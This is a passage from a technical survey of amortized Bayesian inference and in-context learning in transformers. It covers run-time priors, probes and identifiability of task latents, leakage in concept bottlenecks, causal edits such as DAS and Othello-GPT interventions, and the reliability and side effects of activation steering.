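| Distribution, reverse KL | 1.45 | 1.22 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.53 | 1.23 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Maximum posterior probability | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

The distributions in these rows are normalising flows, which can take more flexible shapes than a normal distribution. Matching training data helped every estimator that could use it. The data improved the encoder but could not correct the likelihood, so with the line, all three ended at almost the same error, presumably about the lowest any line can reach on curved data.

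The large error of forward KL in the network test may not be due to misspecification, because Mittal and colleagues found a similar weakness when the assumed model was correct. In that setting, on one-input regressions with a small network, forward KL had an error of 16.1 and reverse KL an error of 0.39. The line test is the fairer comparison, and the difference there was modest.

Encoders trained only on simulated data transferred to real tables to some extent. In linear regression, a transformer trained with reverse KL had an error of about 7.3, compared with 23.5 for parameters drawn at random from the prior. Its estimates were also good starting points for further fitting on each table.

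### One estimate or a distribution

In theory, averaging over the exact posterior gives better predictions than any single estimate. Mittal and colleagues compared the two approaches with learned encoders on 88 tasks in which both the prior and the likelihood were correct, and the single estimates gave better predictions more often.

In one task, the encoder had to infer the weights of a two-layer network that sorted points into five classes. Maximum likelihood reached 89.0% accuracy, while the best learned distribution reached 64.7%. A slow sampling method run separately on each dataset reached 87.9%, so the gap arose because the encoders approximated the posterior badly, not because averaging over a posterior lowers accuracy. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the symmetries of such networks are partly responsible, since a distribution has to represent every equivalent set of weights.

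When the posterior is simple, learned distributions can instead outperform single estimates. In linear regression with 100 inputs, the exact posterior had an error of 14.5, the best learned distribution 22.9 and the single estimates 28.1. The comparison also used only squared error and accuracy, which do not reward correct uncertainty, so it did not penalise single estimates for omitting uncertainty.

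The training loss for maximum likelihood contains no prior term, and in the worked example the exact maximum-likelihood weight is 8 after a single example. However, a network that learns to estimate this weight is still trained on some distribution of tasks, and it can fail outside that distribution like any other network.

### Stating a prior at run time

Another remedy is to train one network on many different priors and let the user choose among them later. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), a transformer whose context can include both ordinary examples and statements about named latents, such as a slope. A statement can give the latent's exact value or a prior over it. The user writes the prior as a histogram, with one probability for each interval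 on a fixed grid.

In training, the generator draws a prior for each latent from a family that includes uniform distributions and mixtures of normals. It then draws the latents from those priors and uses them to generate the data. ACE learns to predict hidden labels and hidden latents from whatever the context contains. In the worked example, a user who expects a weight near 8 could supply a histogram centred there, as long as the grid and the training priors cover that value.

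Chang and colleagues show that ACE's posterior for the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution closely follows the exact posterior when the prior changes. They also use ACE to search for a function's minimum, where users sometimes know roughly where the minimum lies or what value it has.

The interface has two main restrictions. ACE can only accept priors over latents that its designers chose before training. Each latent also has its own histogram, so a user can specify that the slope is probably large and the intercept probably small, but not that a larger slope makes a smaller intercept more likely.

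### A prior made of datasets

Zhu and colleagues remove the need to name any latents by placing 20 complete datasets before the context, each with 50 examples from a different task. All 20 tasks come from the same prior as the new task, so together they show what tasks to expect. A marker separates the datasets, and an ordinary transformer predicts the new task's labels.

In the worked example, suppose the earlier datasets allow 20 weights, drawn from N(8, 1), to be estimated almost exactly. Their average typically lies within about 0.22 of 8. Using this average as the prior mean would typically leave an error of about 0.11 instead of 4 after one example of the new task.

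To test whether the network had pooled all the examples as if they came from one task, Zhu and colleagues kept the new task fixed and changed only the earlier datasets. Its predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian method with the correct prior than to those of one that pooled the data.

The main comparison was with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. A hierarchical version received the same 20 datasets and knew the correct form of the prior, but had to infer its mean. Training used prior means between −8 and 8. The table shows how far each method's predictions were from the ideal ones in logistic regression, a two-class task with eight inputs, after 20 examples of the new task. The figures are KL divergences in thousandths, and lower is better:

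| Method | Prior mean 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 (outside training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC given the true prior | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hierarchical MCMC | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Transformer with earlier datasets | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Transformer without them | 12.6 | 14.1 | 37.0 | 62.7 |

The earlier datasets clearly helped, especially as the prior moved away from zero. The transformer came fairly close to hierarchical MCMC inside the training range and did better outside it. But its advantage outside the range is weak evidence about the quality of its inference, because the hierarchical method assumed that the prior mean lay between −8 and 8 and so could not infer a mean of 10 whatever the data. The transformer had learned no such hard boundary, and a statistician could have given MCMC a wider range.

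In a harder test, Zhu and colleagues used a spiral-shaped prior and again moved its mean outside the training range. The transformer's divergence was 0.262, compared with 0.246 for hierarchical MCMC. Both values are much larger than those in the table, so neither method was accurate. However, the transformer took 0.006 seconds, while MCMC took more than four hours.

A network trained only on priors with light tails, where extreme weights are rare, could handle somewhat heavier tails, but it failed when the tails became so heavy that the prior no longer had a finite variance or mean. Hierarchical MCMC failed at nearly the same tail weights. Training on heavier tails extended the range of tails that both methods could handle.

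One result shows directly that extra evidence can harm a trained network. Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on contexts with up to ten earlier datasets and then gave it more:

| Earlier datasets | Hierarchical MCMC | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 |
| 15 (outside training) | 0.0022 | 0.029 |
| 20 (outside training) | 0.0022 | 0.032 |

The additional datasets came from the same prior, so they could only have helped an exact method, but the transformer's divergence rose about twentyfold. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the input being far longer than any in training.

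Earlier datasets can also make predictions worse when conditions change. Zhu and colleagues predicted air temperatures over central Europe from weather records, with two earlier datasets from the same area. When training covered the full year, the earlier datasets improved the predictions, including those for the following year. When training covered January to June and testing covered July to December, the earlier datasets raised the squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. Validation did not reveal this problem because it used data from the last two weeks of June, on which the model with the earlier datasets did better than the model without them.

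### Which design this favours

The two run-time methods do not support the case for a bottleneck. ACE has named latents, but its queries can attend to every example, and the model of Zhu and colleagues has no explicit latent. Both adapt to new priors because their training included many priors. An explicit model could be trained the same way, but neither study compares one with an implicit model under equal conditions.

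Naming the latents lets a user who knows that a weight is probably near 8 give ACE that information directly, whereas the other method requires 20 suitable datasets. An explicit model that learns its own latent doesn't automatically offer this benefit, because a user cannot state a prior over numbers that acquired their meaning in training. Parametric models are the easiest to correct for a wrong prior, because their latents have a fixed meaning and their users can often apply the division formula. They are also the most vulnerable to a wrong likelihood, as the line fitted to curved data shows.

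### Noticing that something is wrong

In the worked example, checking the first label before doing any inference would have caught the wrong prior. Under the model's assumptions, that label should come from N(0, 2), and a label of 8 is 5.7 standard deviations from the mean. Anyone with the formula can calculate this. A trained network can also assign a probability to each label in the context, but that probability may be wrong when the context is unfamiliar.

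A wrong likelihood can be much harder to notice. In the example with y = x², the best line misses the true curve by at most 0.25 between x = 0 and x = 1, but by 6.75 at x = 3. Because the noise has a standard deviation of 1, even a test designed to detect this curvature would need several hundred examples between 0 and 1 to do so reliably.

Nguyen and colleagues developed a warning system for PFNs that needs no labels for the new queries. It uses a small set of labelled examples, the anchors, from the same distribution as the context. The system briefly fine-tunes the network's decoder to predict the anchors correctly and to contradict the network's original predictions on the new queries. If the queries resemble the anchors, these goals conflict and the anchor error stays high. If the queries are very different, the decoder can achieve both goals and the anchor error falls. The system raises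 an alarm when this error is unusually low compared with trial runs on familiar data.

On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts, and it raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones. If the settings are fixed in advance, theory guarantees that a test at the 5% level with 99 trial runs has a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. But this guarantee doesn't cover the main benchmark results, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifts to help choose the learning rate for each dataset.

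The guarantee of detection is even weaker. It applies only to very severe shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues checked met its condition. They did find the predicted difference in how strongly the two goals conflict on nine of the ten.

The method is also limited to comparing the queries with the context. It does not compare the context with the synthetic tables on which the PFN trained, so it does not test whether the prior is right. If a whole table is unlike anything in the prior, but its context and queries resemble each other, the system would not be expected to flag the mismatch.

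## Reading the task from the latent

Even with a reliable warning that a prediction is unsafe, users would not know which task the model has inferred. To find out, they need to know where the network represents the task and what each direction in that representation means. An explicit model represents the task in its bottleneck, but knowing this doesn't reveal what the numbers there mean, because the training loss rewards only good predictions. In the comparison by Mittal and colleagues, the bottleneck held 256 numbers even when the task had a single slope, and nothing in training reserved one of those numbers for the slope.

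### Decoding the bottleneck

The simplest way to look for a known quantity in a vector is to fit a linear readout, also called a probe. A researcher takes many contexts with known latents z, records the bottleneck vector r for each, and finds the matrix A and offset b that bring Ar + b as close as possible to z. If the readout also predicts z well for new contexts, a weighted sum of the numbers in r is enough to recover z.

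Mittal and colleagues fitted their readouts with a stop-gradient, so the readout's error adjusts only A and b, not the encoder. Without the stop-gradient, this error would also train the encoder to store z, and the test could not show what the encoder had learned from prediction alone.

They also fitted a readout directly to the context, with all the examples joined into one long vector. A comparison of this kind is necessary because a network's hidden states cannot contain information that is absent from its input, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out. A network can only make the information easier to extract. In the table, the first five baseline figures appear to be squared errors and the last two accuracies:

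| Task | Readout from the raw context | Readout from the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | error 0.49 | accurate |
| Sinusoid regression | error 0.33 | accurate |
| Nonlinear regression | error 0.94 | weak |
| Linear classification | error 0.86 | weaker than on most tasks |
| Nonlinear classification | error 0.97 | weaker than on most tasks |
| Raven's matrices | 50% correct | accurate |
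| Gene targeting | 0% correct | accurate |

The sinusoid amplitudes are uniform between −1 and 1, so always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.33, which is their variance. The raw-context readout did no better. A weighted sum of inputs and labels cannot recover an amplitude or a slope when inputs are as often positive as negative, because a larger slope raises some labels and lowers others, and the effects cancel on average. The error of 0.49 in linear regression would make sense if the latent also included an intercept, which is easy to read from the average label. Since the readout cannot infer amplitudes or slopes from the raw context, the encoder must have inferred them.

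### Low scores with innocent causes

Mittal and colleagues say the results are weak because the latents are hard to infer in nonlinear regression and because classification needs more examples. The way they defined the latents probably also contributed.

In nonlinear regression, the readout had to recover the weights of a network whose hidden units can swap places without changing any label. A readout that minimises squared error can therefore do no better than predict the same average weights for every unit, so a poor score is weak evidence that the bottleneck failed to capture the function.

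Linear classification has a similar problem. The formula gives each of the two classes its own weights, w₁ and w₂, but only their difference affects the labels. We can write w₁ as (w₁ + w₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)/2. If both weights come from N(0, 1), each term has a variance of 1/2. The examples carry information only about the second term, so half of the variance of w₁ would remain unexplained even after infinitely many examples. Scoring the difference between the weights would be a fairer test.

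In the larger linear regressions, the weights were easier to decode with fewer inputs, longer contexts and larger models. The first two trends would hold for any method of inference, because a context with fewer examples than inputs cannot fully determine the weights. The effect of model size concerns the encoder, but the bottleneck apparently also widened with model size, from 128 to 512 numbers, which may explain part of the effect.

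### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful readout shows that a vector contains some information, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that a model had not needed for its task. A probe can also succeed by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned arbitrary labels to words, and probes often predicted them well because the hidden states identified each word. They recommended trusting a probe only if it does much better on the real property than on arbitrary labels.

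Memorisation is a minor concern in the synthetic regressions because every context has a new latent. It is still unclear whether the prediction function uses the latent, since it may ignore part of the bottleneck.

The bottleneck makes negative results more informative. If no decoder of any kind can extract a quantity from the bottleneck, the prediction function cannot be using that quantity. In an implicit model, a quantity missing from one layer and position may still affect the answer through another path.

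One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and check whether predictions get worse. Amnesic probing deletes the directions that a probe relies on. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original deletion method was too imprecise. In two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the model more than removing the probe's directions. Two newer methods passed this check. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal shows whether a model depends on the information, while copying the information in from another input shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

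### A rotated latent predicts equally well

Suppose that y = z₁x₁ + z₂x₂, with both weights drawn from N(0, 1). One model's encoder outputs z itself. A second model's encoder outputs a rotated version, z′ = Rz, with

R = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

The second model's prediction function applies the same rotation to the query before multiplying. For z = (2, 1) and x = (1, 3), the two models compute:

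- **Original latent:** 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- **Rotated latent:** z′ = (2, −1) and x′ = (3, 1), so 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5

The predictions agree for every task and query, because rotating two vectors together leaves their product unchanged. The two models therefore have the same training loss. Adding a KL penalty that pulls the latents towards a standard normal distribution would not distinguish them either, because rotation does not change that distribution.

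The coordinates nevertheless mean different things. Raising the first coordinate of z′ by 1 adds 0.6 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second, so a researcher who labelled it "the effect of x₁" would be wrong. A readout trained on the true weights would learn to undo the rotation R. Without those weights, the researcher cannot discover R from the model's predictions.

The encoder could also distort the latent nonlinearly, so a weak linear readout doesn't prove that information is missing. For example, if the encoder stored the cube of a slope drawn from N(0, 1), the prediction function could recover the slope exactly by taking the cube root, but the best linear readout would explain only 60% of the slope's variance.

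Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of the rotation problem. A latent with two or more independent parts can be re-encoded in infinitely many ways that make every new coordinate depend on every old one but leave the distributions of latents and data unchanged. This holds even for distributions that a plain rotation would change. They also trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods meant to separate the underlying factors. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the well-separated models without the true labels.

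### What fixes the meaning of a latent

A statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Researchers often accept a weaker result that leaves harmless details undetermined, such as the order or scale of the latent's parts. Any such result requires something beyond good predictions.

The most direct way to make the latent readable is to train on true latents. A known prediction formula also works, up to any symmetries in the formula. In a parametric model, for example, we can identify the slope because the formula multiplies it by x. Schug and colleagues' theorem on modular tasks, described earlier, requires a decoder of the right form and connected training tasks, and even then it identifies the latent only up to a linear mixture.

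The shape of the prior can help too. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent parts in a mixture, and can recover them up to order and scale if the mixture is linear and the parts are not normally distributed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that non-normal parts break the rotational symmetry of a round normal cloud. For example, uniformly distributed points form a square, whose corners show how it has been rotated.

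In the bottlenecks of Mittal and colleagues, the sinusoid amplitudes are uniformly distributed and linearly decodable, so ICA could in principle find their directions without labels, provided the bottleneck's other contents did not interfere. ICA could not find the directions of the linear regression weights this way, because those weights are normally distributed.

Independence alone is not enough to identify the hidden parts of a nonlinear mixture. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) adds an observed variable that provides information about the hidden parts, such as the time of a measurement. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable is random. Under the theorem's assumptions, this recovers the parts. For task latents, the auxiliary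 variable would have to describe groups of tasks, such as the laboratory that ran each experiment. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts how the hidden parts can affect the data, which removes the need for an auxiliary variable. A researcher would have to justify either method's assumptions for the tasks being studied.

### Named variables that carry something else

A variable named by its labels may still carry information that the name doesn't cover. Most research on this problem, known as leakage, concerns concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These networks first predict human-labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the answer from those values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball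 team in its value for "young", because the team helps it predict "male".

A small example shows how this can happen without any loss of concept accuracy. Suppose that half of the people in each of two equally common classes are young, so that age is useless for predicting the class. A model assigns these values to the concept "young":

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Not young | 0.2 | 0.1 |

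With a threshold of 0.5, all four values give the right age, but they also reveal the class exactly. The model's value carries one bit of information about the class, while the true concept carries none. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this kind of extra information task leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the gain in accuracy over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Here the gain is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

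Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage can still occur with binary values. Joint training encourages leakage because it also adjusts the concept values to reduce the error in the final answer. Training the second stage on true concept labels removes this cause, but it usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete.

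*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model with concept labels shuffled between images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so a model that relied only on their meaning would do no better than chance (10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes). The paper's new model passed this test, but an older one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final stage used continuous concept values.

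In the one-input regression task of Mittal and colleagues, the longest context had 128 pairs, or 256 numbers. This is exactly the size of the explicit models' bottleneck, so the encoder could in principle have stored every example. The successful readout shows that the bottleneck contained the slope in an accessible form, but it may also have contained other information. Trying to decode individual examples from it would be a useful check.

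### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from their company, Guide Labs. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part uses more than 33,000 concepts that an automated system labelled in the training text. The model learns about three times as many unnamed concepts by itself, and the residual holds whatever remains. Because the output stage is linear, the score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

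Even when the sum is exact, a variable's name may be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its calculated effect would be correct, but its name would be incomplete. To discourage this, they replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones throughout early training and about half the time later on.

They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's word scores, by absolute size. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can understand. A language model rated the named concepts on whether each favoured suitable words, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Another measure, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts, rose sharply in the last third of the initial training. None of these measures directly tests whether "sports" also encodes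 gender. Shuffling the labels could test for leakage, but would require training another model.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it, so that everything passed through the concepts, reduced the model's ability too much. Their results suggest that a model of this size can have a partly labelled layer without losing much ability. However, the labels describe the topic and style of a passage, and a rule inferred from examples in a prompt may have no label.

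### Searching an ordinary transformer

An implicit model has no single place from which to read out the task. In the comparison by Mittal and colleagues, the eight-layer transformer received a context of 128 examples and a query as 129 tokens. Its layers therefore produced 1,032 hidden states, any of which could hold part of the task. Mittal and colleagues describe finding a clear task latent in such a model as immensely challenging.

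Later work has made the search easier in some cases. Gibson and colleagues found the task vector in their two-layer transformer by recording the signal on each connection between components, replacing one signal at a time with its average, and measuring how much the prediction changed. They could also compare the network's predictions with four known strategies, though few real tasks come with such a complete list of candidate explanations.

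Han and colleagues found that hidden states form distinct groups for different tasks in language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Together with the task and function vectors described earlier, this makes it fairly practical to identify which of several known tasks a model is performing. This approach is less helpful for an unfamiliar task, because the researcher must already have examples of the candidate tasks.

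Sparse autoencoders break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and need no labelled tasks. But Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random versions do as well as trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs offers an alternative, so it has an interest in this criticism. Still, we would expect such results if the data do not determine a unique set of features, as in the rotation example.

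Researchers can also ask a language model to state the rule it has inferred. Liu and colleagues found that models given examples and told only which attributes mattered generally could not recover the full rule. Adding the correct values for those attributes helped considerably, but including one unnecessary value for each attribute could undo much of the gain.

The tools of 2025 and 2026 have therefore narrowed the gap between implicit and explicit models more for locating a task than for interpreting an unfamiliar one. With an explicit model, researchers still don't have to search for the task representation, but they need the same labels or assumptions to interpret the directions in its latent.

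### A test on gene data

Mittal and colleagues suggest that explicit models could help scientists discover unknown latents. Their gene-targeting task comes closest to a real case of this. It uses 2019 experiments by Norman and colleagues, which targeted genes with CRISPR and then measured the activity of 5,000 genes in individual cells. The model uses cells from one experiment as context to fill in the hidden measurements of another.

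The encoder did not need the names of the targeted genes during training, but a linear readout could recover them from its bottleneck. Learning to fill in missing measurements had led it to represent what the experimenters did to the cells. This is encouraging because the measurements come from real cells rather than a formula.

But the readout was trained on labels the experimenters already had, so it did not discover anything new. The 0% baseline may also make the encoder look better than it is. With 128 cells, the raw context would contain 640,000 numbers, far too many for training a readout on a limited set of experiments. Averaging over cells would reduce these to 5,000. Since targeting a gene normally changes that gene's own activity, the averages alone might reveal many of the targets.

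A stronger test would use cells treated with a drug whose target is hidden from the researchers until they have made their prediction. They could also group the bottleneck vectors without labels and check whether experiments in the same group affect related genes. Rotating the latent preserves the distances between experiments, so these groups would be a safer source of new hypotheses than any single coordinate.

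## Editing the latent to change the prediction

A biologist who can read the targeted gene from a bottleneck may then want to predict how the same cells would have looked with a different target. An explicit model allows this in principle, because the biologist can overwrite the latent and rerun the prediction function. If the prediction changes as it should, the edit also shows more convincingly than a readout that the model uses the latent.

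### Setting a latent and changing the evidence

In the regression through the origin, the context (1, 2), (2, 3) gave a mean slope of 4/3. Suppose a user wants predictions for a slope of 2 instead. Exact inference responds differently to three ways of asking for this:

| Change | Mean slope | Prediction at x = 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Set the slope to 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
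| Rewrite the labels to fit a slope of 2: (1, 2), (2, 4) | 5/3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Keep the labels and move the prior mean to 2, as a run-time prior allows | 5/3 | 5 | 2.5 |

Setting the slope intervenes on the latent, overriding both the prior and the examples, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the noise. Rewriting the labels conditions the same model on different evidence, so the prior still shrinks the slope towards zero. Ten copies of the rewritten pair would raise the prediction to 5.88, but no finite number would raise it to 6.

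Setting the latent to a value can also lead to a different prediction from learning that it has that value. Suppose the line has an intercept too, and that slope and intercept are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. Before any examples arrive, someone who learns that the slope is 2 should expect an intercept of 1, and so predict 7 at x = 3. Someone who sets the slope to 2 has learned nothing about the intercept, so they should still expect it to be 0 and predict 6. An agent has to make the same distinction when it treats its own actions as evidence.

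### Swapping part of the latent on Alchemy

Mittal and colleagues tested edits on the Alchemy task, whose latent combines a graph, a potion map and a stone map. To change only the graph, they first had to find where the model represents it. They used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The search for one part works as follows:

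1. Choose two tasks, the base and the source, that differ only in that part.
2. Run the model on a context from each task with the same query, and record the vectors b and s at a chosen location, such as the bottleneck.
3. Run the base again, but give it the source's values within a 10-dimensional subspace. The new vector is b + P(s − b), where P projects onto the subspace.
4. Compare the answer with the true answer for the changed task, and adjust the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the error.

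The rotated latent from the discussion of readouts shows why the search is necessary. The model in that example stored the weights (2, 1) as (2, −1) and turned the query (1, 3) into (3, 1). To raise the first weight by 1, an editor has to add (0.6, −0.8) to the stored vector, which correctly moves the prediction from 5 to 6. Adding 1 to the first stored number would move the prediction to 8.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, on pairs of tasks held out from the search, that produce the right answer. Some swaps don't change the right answer, so even an edit with no effect would get those cases right. Mittal and colleagues therefore reported

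(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy without any edit. If the baseline were 60% and the swaps were right 90% of the time, the corrected score would be 0.75.

Edits at the explicit model's bottleneck gave correct counterfactual predictions. In the implicit model, the same kind of search found no subspace that did.

This evidence comes from one task and one search method. The failure in the implicit model is the weaker part of the evidence because each search covers one location and ten dimensions, whereas a transformer can spread a latent over many layers and tokens. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that DAS requires a manual search for the right number of dimensions, and introduces a variant that learns it. It is therefore unclear whether a wider search would have succeeded.

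The test that succeeded at the bottleneck was also fairly easy. The base and the source share the other two parts, so the right answer after the swap is the source task's own answer, and copying the entire bottleneck would reproduce the source's prediction by construction. The experiment shows that ten of the 256 dimensions are enough. It does not show that an editor can change the graph without disturbing the potion map, because the two contexts had the same potion map. A source that differed in all three parts would have tested this.

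*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a fuller form of DAS that gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. Even then, a successful swap may not mean that the network stores the variable as a unit. The original DAS study found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another, but the subspace turned out to be made up of smaller representations of the two words' identities.

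### Why a transformer can undo an edit

An explicit model's prediction function gets information about the task only from the latent. In an implicit model, the layers after an edit can still attend to the original examples and recompute the old latent.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) observed this in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer they trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. The transformer never saw a board, but a small neural network could read the state of each square from the transformer's hidden states with an error as low as 1.7%. The board state is not a task latent, but editing it raises the same problem. In the example they show, Li and colleagues flipped one disc in the hidden state of the last move, and the next layer flipped it back.

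They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from about the fourth onwards, five layers in all. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) also found that edits to Othello-GPT had to cover enough layers. It suggests this is because later layers still use information written by earlier ones, and because the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points to the hidden states of earlier moves, which the edits did not change and which carry information about the real board into later layers.

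An edit can also be less effective if it is made at too late a layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) switched a transformer from one variant of Othello to another by rotating its hidden states. The rotation worked at any of the first seven layers. At the eighth and last layer, it worked for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on, because the network had already finished computing under the old variant.

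Some standard transformers are nevertheless easy to edit at a single point. In the two-layer networks of Gibson and colleagues, replacing the task vector changed the predictions to match, because the last component got its task information only from that vector. The success of such an edit therefore depends on whether the later computation has another route to the context. An explicit design guarantees that it doesn't, but training sometimes produces the same result without such a design.

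Language models seem to lie in between. In the tests by Hendel and colleagues described earlier, the model usually followed an inserted task vector rather than conflicting examples in the prompt, although its later layers could have read those examples.

### How reliable steering is

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and task vectors on a much larger scale than the original studies, with up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 word tasks such as antonyms and translation. They compared the accuracy of a model given only a vector with that of the same model given five examples. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy:

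| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

These figures are generous because Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for every pair. Extraction was part of the problem. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included about 10% of the attention heads, and it kept improving up to 50%. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

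*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) describes in-context vectors, which researchers build from pairs of good and bad answers and add to the hidden states at every layer and every token. This edit leaves no unedited hidden states for later layers to use, but it also disturbs far more of the computation than a narrower one would.

Steering vectors usually target a behaviour, such as honesty, rather than a task. The common method is to average the hidden states for answers that show the behaviour, subtract the average for answers that don't, and add the difference to the hidden states while the model runs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 multiple-choice datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average effect was in the intended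 direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the other way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering worked better where the differences between paired answers all pointed in a similar direction, and where the two groups of hidden states had little overlap. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single added vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relation across 50 behaviours between the separation of the two groups and the success of steering. Its result may differ because it measured the distance between the group averages, whereas Braun and colleagues also took into account the spread within each group, which can make groups overlap even when their averages are far apart.

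Steering also changes behaviours it wasn't meant to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and used another language model to score the output on 67 behaviours. A typical edit significantly shifted 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

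The side effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because similarity is symmetric. Such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A method that estimates how an edit spreads through the layers correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68–78% of the cases it flagged as major.

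These studies show that steering is unreliable, but not that a bottleneck would be better, because none of them ran the same measurements on an explicit model. Behaviours such as thoroughness may also overlap in meaning with others, which would make some side effects unavoidable in any design. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering for sadness also changed how strongly a model's internal state indicated anger.

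### Prompts and steering as shifts in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples and steering vectors act on the same quantity, the model's belief in a latent concept. Examples supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior. On a log scale, the two effects add:

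log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constant a sets how strongly the model responds to steering, while γ and α set how much the examples add to the log odds. If α were zero, each example would add the same amount, as in exact inference with independent examples. A positive α makes later examples add less.

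The formula predicts how many examples a model needs before the concept becomes more likely than not. With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Near these thresholds, a small change in the prompt or the steering can abruptly change the model's behaviour.

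Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered in character, for instance as a psychopath. The predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The predicted thresholds had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones.

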